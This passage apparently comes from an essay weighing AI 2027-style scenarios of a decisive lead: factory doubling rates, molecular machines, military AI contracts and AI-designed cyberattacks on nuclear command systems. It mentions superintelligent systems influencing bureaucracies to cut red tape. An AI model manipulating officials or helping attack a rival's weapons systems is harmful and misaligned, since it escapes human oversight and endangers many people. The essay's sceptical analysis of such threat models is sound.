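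At one doubling a year, a four-month lead gives the leader only 26% more factories than its rival, and a difference in starting size could easily matter more. China's manufacturing output is nearly twice that of the United States, so the United States would have to start almost a year earlier just to match it. With machines that double every week, a four-month lead would give the leader more than 100,000 times as many as its rival. The argument about engineering difficulty is therefore strong for familiar kinds of robots and factories, but its strength for molecular machines depends on whether someone can get them to work before rivals find out. Nobody has built such a machine, so the leader would first have to do the kind of slow laboratory work in which Moriarty's team failed with diamond.

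AI Futures Project expects superintelligent systems to remove many of the obstacles themselves, and suggests they could, for example, influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. Persuading officials is quicker than building factories, and a government that believed it was in a race might need little persuading. But permission isn't the only obstacle, and it isn't always granted. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI companies need data centres for their next round of experiments, and the buildings are large enough for any rival with satellites to find.

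The US military is also adopting AI. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $800 million with four AI companies, earlier than *AI 2027* had predicted. But neutralising a nuclear arsenal would take much more than software contracts. A country would have to find submarines at sea, destroy or disable nearly every warhead at once, and be confident beforehand that it could. Better AI might find submarines in existing sensor data, or design the necessary missiles in an afternoon. It could also look for weaknesses in the computers that control a rival's weapons, which would not require factories.

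AI's advantages count most in a cyberattack, because the attack's designers can copy their tools freely and rehearse on simulated networks thousands of times a day. But the simulations would reflect only what the designers believe about the rival's systems. Stuxnet's makers reportedly had centrifuges like Iran's to practise on, but no one can buy a copy of another country's nuclear command system, and probing the real one risks revealing the plan. The attack would also have to work everywhere on the first attempt, including on submarines whose crews may be out of contact for weeks and can carry out orders that don't arrive over a computer network.
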